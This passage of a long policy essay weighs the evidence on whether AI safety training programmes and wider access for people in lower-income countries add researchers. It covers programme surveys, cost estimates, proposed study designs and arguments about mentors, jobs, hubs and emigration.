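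In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents named research or technical skills as a way MATS had helped them, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff. Skills were the most common single answer, although the website concludes that people name them less often than connections and credentials. The CV, connections and reference together received 75 mentions. But a fellow who credits MATS with a better CV could still have entered the field without it. The published results do not include what alumni think they would otherwise have done, or where they lived when they applied.

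### What happened after Condor Camp

Condor Camp is closer to the Accra example, because its organisers looked for students who were new to AI safety. They reported these results for the 24 participants in the South African camp of November 2024, according to Manifund:

| Result | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for an entry-level position, such as a fellowship | 33% | About 8 |
| Passed the first screening | All who applied | About 8 |
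| Went further in the selection process | 8% | About 2 |
| Worked on building the local AI safety community | 25% | 6 |
| Took part in evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute | 8% | About 2 |

The six community builders, four at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch, founded the first AI safety groups at their universities. The groups may turn out to be the camp's most important result, since each can introduce new students to the subject every year at little cost. If both last and recruit well, the camp could bring researchers into the field who never attended it.

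The application results are weaker evidence. All eight applicants passed the first screening, but most applicants do at some programmes, including MATS in summer 2026. Getting two people past that stage cost about $30,500 each, if the whole $61,004 budget counts towards that aim. The organisers do not report that either got a position.

The organisers also compared participants' answers from the start and end of the week. The share with career goals related to AI safety rose by 12 percentage points, or about three people. Such a comparison is reasonably good evidence of what participants learned, since few students would pick up much about AI safety in the same week at home. It is much weaker evidence of what careers they will follow, because people tend to be enthusiastic after a week with new friends and good speakers, and they know what answer the organisers are hoping for. Some participants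 also seem to have skipped questions. Seven people made up 38.89% of those who compared the camp with similar events, so only 18 answered that question.

Condor followed its Brazilian participants for longer, contacting one group after six months and another after a year. About 70% replied. It found that 4% had AI safety positions, 23% had done AI safety research and 25% were working on community building. After the latest Brazilian camp, the organisers asked participants how likely they would have been to achieve similar things without it, and 82% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

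This is the right question to ask, and the answer is plausible for students who had hardly heard of the field. But participants were guessing what they would have done without the camps, and the organisers published the results in a fundraising appeal. "Similar things" could also include joining a reading group. Only 4% are in AI safety positions, so most of what the camps can claim to have caused so far is interest and early experience. The published results for the South African camp do not show whether any participants were still in the field years later.

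### Learning faster and learning at all

ARENA, whose curriculum BASE wanted to use, runs its own bootcamp in London. About 370 people applied for its seventh round, held in January and February 2026, and 29 took part. ARENA surveyed all 29 at the start and end. On a ten-point scale, their average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0, and in testing language models from 4.5 to 7.9. Participants estimated that they would have needed about 9.4 weeks to learn the four weeks of core material on their own.

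ARENA participants' belief that AI safety was the right field for them rose only from 8.3 to 8.7. Most were evidently convinced before they arrived, as ARENA intended, since it had advertised mainly to people who knew the field. The course probably helped these people enter the field sooner or better prepared, but changed few minds about entering it. When it ended, four participants were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and one of them credited the course directly. Nearly all the others were applying or planned to. The survey was taken on the last day, so it doesn't show how many got jobs.

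The list of participants' countries includes Argentina and Turkey, which are lower-income countries on the World Bank's list, but no country in Africa or South Asia. ARENA's fourth round, in 2024, included people from India and South Africa. Neither report gives the number of participants from each country, so the two lists can't establish a trend. The reports also don't include ARENA's cost per participant, which a reader of one of them asked for to compare it with other programmes.

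The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught much of the same curriculum in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025, so that people could keep their jobs. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Participants paid a bond of A$150, which they got back with A$15 extra if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, the 19 put their chance of finishing the curriculum on their own at 41.8% on average.

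If those guesses are right, about eight of the 19 would have finished anyway, and about 11 finished because of TARA. It spent A$18,880 in total, or roughly A$1,700 for each additional person who finished. That is very cheap, partly because volunteers did much of the work and the venues were free. But finishing a course is a long way from a research career. Three participants had found part-time safety work through their projects, and another had accepted a place on a research programme. TARA did not estimate how many of these four would have done so without the programme.

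TARA is a promising model for a city such as Nairobi because participants don't have to quit their jobs, travel or get a visa. But its results may not carry over, because Sydney and Melbourne had enough suitable people to fill a room every Saturday, and the participants could all afford the bond.

### Estimates of added researchers

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to estimate how many people the camp had brought into the field. Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online.

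In the tracked group, 21 people had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project or any follow-up to it. Arb then removed people with earlier research experience in related fields, because they might well have moved into AI safety without help. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the group, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal, and another eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If none of the 90% who did not respond changed direction because of the camp, it was pivotal for only 1.6% of all participants.

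Arb settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. It combined this with a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and about 100 participants. The last column below shows the same calculation with the 1.6% figure.

| Annual budget | Cost per added researcher at 10% | At 5% | At 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,500 |

Arb's headline range, $12,000 to $30,000, uses the two middle values. Arb calculated that grants for people to train themselves in AI safety cost about $53,000 a year, and that not all of those grants produce a researcher. The camp therefore looks cheap unless the true rate is near the bottom of its range. But these sums leave out the participants' unpaid time, which is a real burden for anyone who has to work in the evenings.

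The main weakness is that Arb had no comparison group. AI safety was growing quickly in those years, and some people who had published nothing when they joined a camp would have published later anyway. Excluding people with research experience reduces the problem but relies on a guess about who needed the camp. A physicist might have needed it, and a student with no publications might have been planning a career in AI safety for years.

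Arb's independence is also open to question. Gavin Leech, one of its founders, is a former participant and appears in the assessment as a typical researcher the camp produced, but he left the work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed, but found several clear cases. That makes it more believable that the camp has some effect, though its size remains uncertain.

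BlueDot Impact's follow-up of its 2022 alignment course used a similar method with a larger group. The course accepted 342 of 450 applicants and cost £440 per student. From online profiles and an alumni survey, BlueDot's staff judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024.

Only 20 of the 105 newcomers had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot thought that most of these 20 would not have entered the field without the course, and that the course had mainly helped the other 85 enter sooner or do better work. The course cost about £150,000 in total, which is £1,400 per newcomer if all 105 count and £7,500 if only the 20 do. Even the higher figure is low, though it leaves out what other programmes and employers later spent on the same people.

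BlueDot's staff had to infer from an application form what each person would have done without the course. The 108 applicants who did not get an offer could have served as a comparison group. If, say, a quarter of them had also entered the field by 2024, the course would deserve much less credit for the 37% of students who were working in it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because BlueDot presumably accepted the stronger applicants.

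There is even less evidence for the regional programmes. In its Manifund funding request, ILINA refers to its "creditable record" of helping Africans into leading fellowships and organisations, but gives no numbers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's closing account of the Cape Town fellowship is mostly about research projects. The fellowship ended only in April 2026, so it is too early for evidence about long careers.

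### Asking people how they got into the field

Another approach is to ask people already working in the field what brought them to it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has done this twice to help it decide what to fund.

In 2020, a funder surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future, including AI safety. It mainly invited people whom it or its advisers knew and thought promising (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). On one measure, respondents gave organisations about 40% of the credit for their largest steps forward, and conversations with particular people about 30%. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit given to local and university groups.

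The way the funder chose respondents made it almost certain that the results would fit the idea that personal contact matters and that a student in Accra is at a disadvantage. The funder asked people its advisers already knew, who were more likely to have studied at famous universities. Rose acknowledges that the data consist mainly of success stories. They leave out people who became interested and gave up, and people who never had the chance.

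The second survey, in 2023, asked 329 people to name, unprompted, the four most important influences on their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20%. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, and five named the online version of the alignment course.

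That low count is weak evidence of how much MATS helps the people it admits, because MATS was about two years old and few of the respondents could have taken part. A website with thousands of readers would do better in a survey like this than a programme that transformed the careers of all 30 of its fellows.

The individual histories that Asya collected are more informative about how influences combine. Marius Hobbhahn, who credits MATS with making Apollo Research possible, received a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and he was already doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in early 2023. He would very probably have been in the field without the fellowship. MATS seems to have changed what he did there, and Apollo now employs other people.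 A count of the researchers MATS added to the field would exclude Hobbhahn and could miss Apollo altogether.

### A study that could measure the effect

A better test would follow applicants who were narrowly admitted and those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar in ability and motivation. If many more of the admitted group are in the field two years later, the programme is a likely reason.

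At MATS, the study would compare the last people each stream chose with the first it passed over. For summer 2026, it could compare the 63 people on the waiting list with the 63 people with offers who ranked closest to them. The researchers would record where everyone lived when they applied, because a successful fellow from Nairobi may be living in London by the end. After two years, someone who did not know who had received offers would judge which applicants were working in the field.

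One round would be far too small. If about half of each group were in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 17 percentage points. If a fifth of each group lived in lower-income countries, the margin for them alone would be about 38 points, enough to hide almost any effect. Six rounds, which MATS now runs in two years, would reduce these margins to about 7 and 16 points. Smaller programmes such as Pivotal and the Cape Town fellowship would have to pool their results.

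Rejected applicants may also join another programme. Chris Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and found that 72 of them, or 11%, had gone on to another fellowship. The share could well be higher among people who narrowly missed a place, since they still need one. If any good fellowship raises a person's chance of working in the field from 50% to 70%, and 30% of the rejected group join another one, then 56% of that group would end up in the field, and the study would show a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

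A funder deciding whether to keep one programme going needs the 14-point figure, because the alternatives would still exist if it closed. The 20-point figure is more useful for judging whether fellowships work at all. It can be estimated by dividing the 14-point gap by 0.7, the difference between the groups in the share who did any fellowship. The two figures may be closer together for people in lower-income countries, since visa restrictions and lack of money rule out many of the alternatives.

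Nine of the 34 people selected for ARENA's seventh round could not attend. If visa refusals are a common reason for this in some countries, a comparison that leaves those people out would make the programme look better than it is for applicants there. The main comparison should therefore include everyone who received an offer, whether or not they attended.

Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff could overstate the programme's effect, because they may compete for the same jobs. If a fellow takes a post that a rejected applicant would otherwise have got, the study counts one success and one failure, although the field has gained nobody. Rejection may also inflate the estimate by discouraging people who would have carried on if they had never applied. Researchers could ask employers whether they would have filled each post without the fellow, and ask rejected applicants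 why they stopped.

They would also have to keep in touch with people who have no reason to reply. MATS could ask for permission to follow up on the application form, before decisions are made, and pay accepted and rejected applicants the same amount to answer. Public profiles would fill some gaps, but using them requires clear rules about who counts as working in AI safety. Chris Clay used AI tools and his own judgement to decide this, and estimated that about 30 of the 647 were at frontier companies outside the explicit safety teams. Counting those 30 as successes could change the result.

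A lottery would be more convincing than comparing applicants just above and just below the selection line. Mentors could choose their clear favourites as usual, then name two people they would be equally happy to supervise for each remaining place and pick one at random. Any later difference between those who were offered places and those who weren't would be due to the offer or to luck, and with enough people the luck would even out. Selection near the line is already so uncertain that few fellows would lose much under a lottery, though they might dislike the idea.

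Both designs begin with people who apply, so neither can measure how a camp or poster affects students who have never heard of the field. Condor or ILINA could test that by listing 40 universities, advertising at 20 of them chosen at random, and asking the large fellowships a year later how many applications came from each university. This would cost much less than a camp, but the fellowships would have to be willing to share the numbers.

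## Arguments for and against spending on wider access

No programme has run a study that could show how many researchers wider access would add to the field, so funders have to rely largely on argument. Supporters of wider access want more and better AI safety research. They also want fairness, meaning that people in lower-income countries should have a real chance to do this work and that their countries should have a say in how the world governs AI.

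Evidence that wider access improves research doesn't show that it improves representation, or vice versa. If graduates from Nairobi wrote excellent papers at Anthropic, research would gain, but Kenya might have no more influence over AI than before. A Kenyan official who learned enough to negotiate well over an AI treaty would improve representation even if they never wrote a paper.

### Talent where few have looked

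The untapped-talent argument is that able people live everywhere, but training programmes have looked for them mainly in a few rich countries. Recruiters also tend to find the most obvious candidates first, so they should find more talent with another $10,000 in Accra than in Berkeley, where several programmes already compete for the same students.

The organisers of a proposed 12-week fellowship for Latin Americans thought the region had significant untapped potential but lacked the usual routes into established programmes. They planned to look beyond conventional credentials and wanted seven mentors for a first trial. MATS also says it looks for people whom traditional recruitment might overlook, such as technical researchers with no machine-learning experience.

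Funders have spent far less in some regions than in others. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave more than $150 million in 2025, according to Asya, who works on the team. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), a survey of the region by a Brazilian author, estimates that the same funder has put roughly $800,000 into AI safety capacity there across a handful of grants, about 0.5% of what the team spent in 2025 alone. Some of the $150 million supported online courses that Latin Americans can take, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

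The premise that able people live everywhere needs qualifying, because the share of adults who are ready for a research fellowship surely varies between countries, even if potential varies little. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* cites an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. The other 30% are still a very large group, and a fellowship can reach some of them, but it can do little for people whose schools failed them 15 years earlier.

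*Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* (2023), by an organiser of Condor Camp, raises a different doubt, that the most talented people might find opportunities abroad anyway. This is fairly convincing for someone who already has papers at leading conferences, but much less so for a capable student who has never heard of AI safety, or for a Nigerian who can't get a visa for Berkeley however good their papers are. Newcomers need the most training, though, so the people who gain most from a programme may take the longest to become researchers.

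The same essay warns that careless outreach can do harm. Funding for the field shrank after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and scandals damaged its reputation. Professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. In a country with no established field, an amateurish first programme could put people off for years. The author advises organisers to start small, for example by training a few colleagues.

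### Representation and local knowledge

The representation argument doesn't depend on finding exceptional researchers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* argues that Africans can see risks that global discussions may overlook, and that global rules may neglect those risks if Africans have little part in writing the rules. In Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, activists fear that the authorities could use facial-recognition cameras for surveillance. In Ghana, a group used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence the presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. Only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Orembo (2026) similarly argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the global agenda increasingly measures one category of risk while overlooking others.

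These arguments rest on a broader idea of AI safety than most fellowships use. The African agenda covers job losses and environmental damage as well as catastrophes. A fellow who spends 12 weeks in Berkeley studying how a language model works internally learns little that would help a city decide what to do about its cameras. To serve this broader aim, a programme would have to let people work on local problems, as ILINA does in some of its research areas.

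Some critics would object to the programmes altogether. According to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, critics in the tradition of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that talk of existential risk draws money and attention away from the harms AI already causes. On that view, more safety fellowships in Africa could leave Africans worse off. The essay replies that concerns about existential risk and present harms overlap in gradual disempowerment, which resembles the dependency and loss of sovereignty that Latin Americans have long worried about.

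Local knowledge can also improve the research itself. At the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, researchers built MiJaBench, a set of English and Portuguese prompts that target different minority groups and test whether a model will refuse. How often a model refused could change sharply depending on which group the prompt targeted. Safety measures also tend to work less well in languages with little training data, so people who speak those languages can find failures that a tester who speaks only English would miss. But the MiJaBench researchers did this work in Brazil, so the example supports funding local research jobs more than paying for people to travel to Berkeley.

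Other institutions want to do similar testing. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* describes the launch of a network of research institutions in Asia, Africa and Latin America that will evaluate AI in local languages and conditions. Industry representatives at the launch acknowledged that covering thousands of languages would be hard.

International governance is another reason for funders to train people in many countries. Rules on advanced AI may work only if many governments adopt and enforce them, and a government without its own experts has to rely on someone else's. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the European Union's AI Act and other frameworks from rich countries are gaining influence while most poorer countries are left out. The Latin American survey found that the Act had influenced laws or bills in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia,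 but none of these laws or bills contains a threshold for computing power or a provision on losing control of AI. The survey also lists Kenya as the only member from the global south in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although the African agenda found no dedicated institute in Africa.

The policy case for wider access is weak where governments have little leverage over AI developers. Latin American countries build none of the leading models, so a clause on loss of control in Peruvian law would have little to regulate. Safety expertise is probably worth more in countries with large markets or diplomatic influence. The survey suggests that Brazil could one day help broker agreements between larger powers. If so, a funder might do better to train a few well-placed officials and advisers than many young machine-learning researchers. A fellow from Lagos can explain Nigerian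 conditions to a laboratory in Berkeley but has no mandate to represent Nigeria.

### Whether mentors are the bottleneck

Opponents of spending on access often reply that the field already has plenty of applicants but too few supervisors. In summer 2026, MATS had about 22 applicants for every mentor.

If mentor availability limits the number of places, a larger applicant pool changes who gets in but not how many. Suppose ten excellent applicants from lower-income countries replace the ten weakest fellows in a round. If each does 20% more useful research than the person they replace, the field gains the equivalent of two fellows. In terms of fairness, however, all ten places count as a gain because they now go to people from lower-income countries.

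MATS's own figures cast some doubt on the shortage of mentors. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the programme, wrote in a comment on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. That could mean mentors are plentiful, since MATS turned away almost three in four of those who offered to supervise. It could also mean that MATS raised its standards or that weaker candidates began to apply, in which case many of those it turned away would have made poor mentors.

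MATS may also lack the capacity for more fellows. It has far more mentors than in 2022, but each extra fellow needs office space, housing and a stipend. MATS also considers research diversity when it chooses mentors, so it may turn down a good mentor whose subject others already cover. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. MATS could learn more by asking the mentors it rejects whether they would supervise someone remotely, and tracking how any resulting projects turn out.

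SPAR provides some evidence that more people are willing to supervise. In the same discussion, Kidd said SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He would bet that SPAR participants' research has significantly less impact on average, but he acknowledged that the two groups differ in many ways.

People in the field also disagree about which mentors are good. One critic replied to Kidd that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd thinks the programme has steadily improved at training and placing researchers. If the critic is right, good mentors are very scarce, whatever the acceptance rate, and more applicants, from any country, would do little for the research that matters most.

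### Too few jobs

A shortage of jobs would be harder for a training programme to work around. Kidd reports that applications from mentors are growing 1.5-fold a year, and applications from would-be fellows faster still, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. Over four years, those rates would multiply mentor applications by about five and working researchers by about 2.4. Kidd, who runs a training programme and admits the conflict of interest, concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraints. But the figures would also fit a field that cannot create jobs fast enough.

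By one estimate, research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If the field employed 3,000 researchers and grew by 25% a year, it would create 750 posts, or about one for every three fellows. A fellow's odds of getting a post are probably better than that, because some fellows go back to a degree and others take several fellowships in a row. Even so, a programme in Nairobi whose graduates all apply to employers in London would mostly add competitors for the same posts.

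Funding local research jobs avoids this problem. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, Anthonio Oladimeji says that most people doing AI safety work in Africa do it alongside other work, with no dedicated support. Paying one of them a salary would add research time immediately, without a visa or a new training course. But it would require an institution to employ the person and a senior colleague to judge the work, and both are scarce in the region.

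### The case for hubs

Some people would rather spend the money in Berkeley and London because they think researchers learn faster there. MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because it considers daily contact with the rest of the group a core part of the programme. Asya's list of projects worth starting includes programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area for mid-career professionals.

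The career histories that Asya collected show how meeting people in person can lead to work. Max Nadeau, now at Coefficient Giving, went to a workshop in the Bay Area expecting to stay three days. Someone he met there offered him a teaching post on a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research. He stayed six weeks, and the post turned into an internship. Neel Nanda, by contrast, describes an internship with a Berkeley research centre as "a bit of a mess", partly because he did it remotely with an eight-hour time difference, although the work was also a poor fit.

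Asya picked these people because they had succeeded, and admits the selection is somewhat cherry-picked. Several had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge, so they probably had advantages besides a visit to California. The histories don't include people who moved to Berkeley and got nothing from it, or people who did good work from Accra.

Kidd's experience suggests that a short visit can be enough to make useful connections. He flew from Australia to a workshop in Berkeley in the winter of 2021–22, and thinks that without it he would have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow. A travel grant could pay for a Kenyan researcher to make a similar visit for much less than three months' rent, but the researcher might not be free to stay if an opportunity came up. Nadeau took a semester off from college to do his internship, whereas a Kenyan on a visitor visa would probably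 have had to turn it down and fly home.

People who can't get a visa at all can't train in a hub, so remote mentoring could be the best use of money for them, even if remote fellows learned only half as much as fellows in Berkeley.

### Organisers and founders

Others agree that the field lacks people but think it needs organisers more than junior researchers. Asya argues that if someone who could do useful research instead spent a short time bringing an equally able friend into the field for a whole career, the friend's work would outweigh the research given up. Asya thinks many of the people larger safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to start a training organisation.

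80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that the field would have grown much less without people who deliberately worked to expand it. Such people seem hard to hire. An employer may get hundreds of applications to manage a programme and find no more than five suitable candidates, while a research post attracts dozens of suitable candidates.

This argument about roles applies in Buenos Aires as much as in Berkeley. According to the Latin American survey, two of the region's best-known programmes have closed: Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. But the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has grown to a couple of hundred members and runs courses, weekly workshops and research sprints. If one or two reliable organisers can keep a group like that going, paying their salaries might widen access more than paying for several airfares.

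Organisers in poorer countries may also find it harder to stay. According to the 2023 essay on lower-income countries, they more often have to help with family bills and feel they have few career prospects. When funding slowed after the FTX collapse, some left for other work and did not return when grants resumed. A three-year salary would reduce this risk more than a larger grant for one camp.

Kidd's critics doubt that more organisers would help by default. One argued that people who start safety organisations need their own understanding of the field's central problems, and that MATS suffers because almost none of its staff are great researchers. Another thought multiplier effects were easy to overestimate because recruits drift towards easier problems. Both concerns could be more serious far from a hub, where an organiser has fewer experienced people to ask, so there is reason to fund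 advice and visits as well as the organiser's salary.

### When trained researchers leave

If a programme trains someone in Nairobi and that person moves to London, the field still gains a researcher. A funder who cares only about research output has little reason to object, and may prefer the move if people work better in hubs. A funder who wants more expertise in Kenya could count the same outcome as a failure.

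Nobody seems to have measured how often alumni settle abroad, and no programme appears to publish figures on where its alumni live. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but not how many of them returned home. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, respondents described publications and other achievements, such as founding organisations, which don't show whether their home countries gained or lost. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* gives an estimate that 42% of "top-tier AI research" migrates abroad, presumably meaning researchers. That figure covers AI in general and probably includes moves between rich countries, so it is weak evidence about Kenyan or Brazilian safety fellows.

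Many trainees will probably leave their home regions. The Latin American survey concludes that the region's training route mostly "feeds people outward". Members of the Buenos Aires group have published on how to supervise AI systems and monitor their reasoning, but they do much of this work at hackathons, with volunteers and little computing power. The survey found no university in the region with a technical AI safety laboratory. Regional programmes may also treat departure as success, since the achievements ILINA claims on Manifund include places at leading organisations, many of them abroad.

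Wider access can also harm the field. The 2023 essay describes people its author had recently met who became convinced of the case for AI safety, left lower-income countries for fellowships and ended up doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. These are anecdotes, and the essay notes that the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. Still, someone with a new visa and relatives to support may find it hard to refuse the best-paid job on offer.

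Evidence from outside AI suggests that emigration need not be a pure loss. *Do international scholarships lead to brain drain?*, published by the Association of Commonwealth Universities, describes a survey and interviews with African alumni of foreign universities. Many struggled to decide whether to return, and resolved this by maintaining working relationships across continents. Some returned after spending most of their adult lives abroad and made significant contributions, including founding organisations. University alumni differ from safety fellows, and people who agree to an interview may be those who kept their ties to home.

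A programme could help emigrants keep ties with their home countries by paying them to teach there for a few weeks a year or to supervise a local student remotely. It could also offer a year's salary to fellows who want to return. Forcing people to return seems less useful. The American home-residence rule already requires some J-1 visitors to go home for two years, but their countries gain little research if nobody there can employ them.

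### Which spending follows from which premise

The table shows roughly what $100,000 would buy. Every row uses costs that programmes and applicants have faced, except the last, which uses the pay of the hypothetical developer in Nairobi.

| Spending | What $100,000 would buy | Premises that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and visa funds | Visa costs for 25 people, at the $4,000 L needed for Britain | Researchers learn much faster in hubs, and able people are turning down places for lack of money |
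| Regional fellowships | Four places, at the cost of the Cape Town fellowship | Visas keep out able people, and they learn much more together than alone |
| Remote mentoring | 20 scholarships at ILINA's $5,000, before staff costs | Good mentors have time to spare, and distance costs fellows fairly little |
| Local research jobs | Nearly 11 years of work at the developer's US$770 a month, before overheads | Countries need their own experts, and trained people leave because they can't find work |

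The numbers in the middle column can't be compared directly as measures of value. A visa payment helps only someone who has already won a place, and the fellowship pays for everything else. Hiring a local researcher for a year produces a year of work, but training someone for that long may lead to a career or to nothing. A qualified researcher would probably also cost more than the developer earns.

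Travel and visa funds are the easiest of these options to try, because a funder pays only when someone has an offer and can stop if few people claim the money. But they don't help applicants whose nationality bars them from taking part, and they may speed up emigration. Local jobs can help those applicants and may slow emigration, but a funder has to commit for years before learning whether the spending works.

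Representation also depends on who provides the money. The Latin American survey points out that foreign donors linked to effective altruism pay for most of the region's safety programmes. Local institutions are therefore wary of appearing to serve someone else's agenda, and the whole field could collapse if one donor withdrew. A research post that a university in Nairobi or São Paulo helps fund would take longer to arrange than a foreign grant, but it would give the university a reason to continue the work and more freedom to choose what its researchers study.
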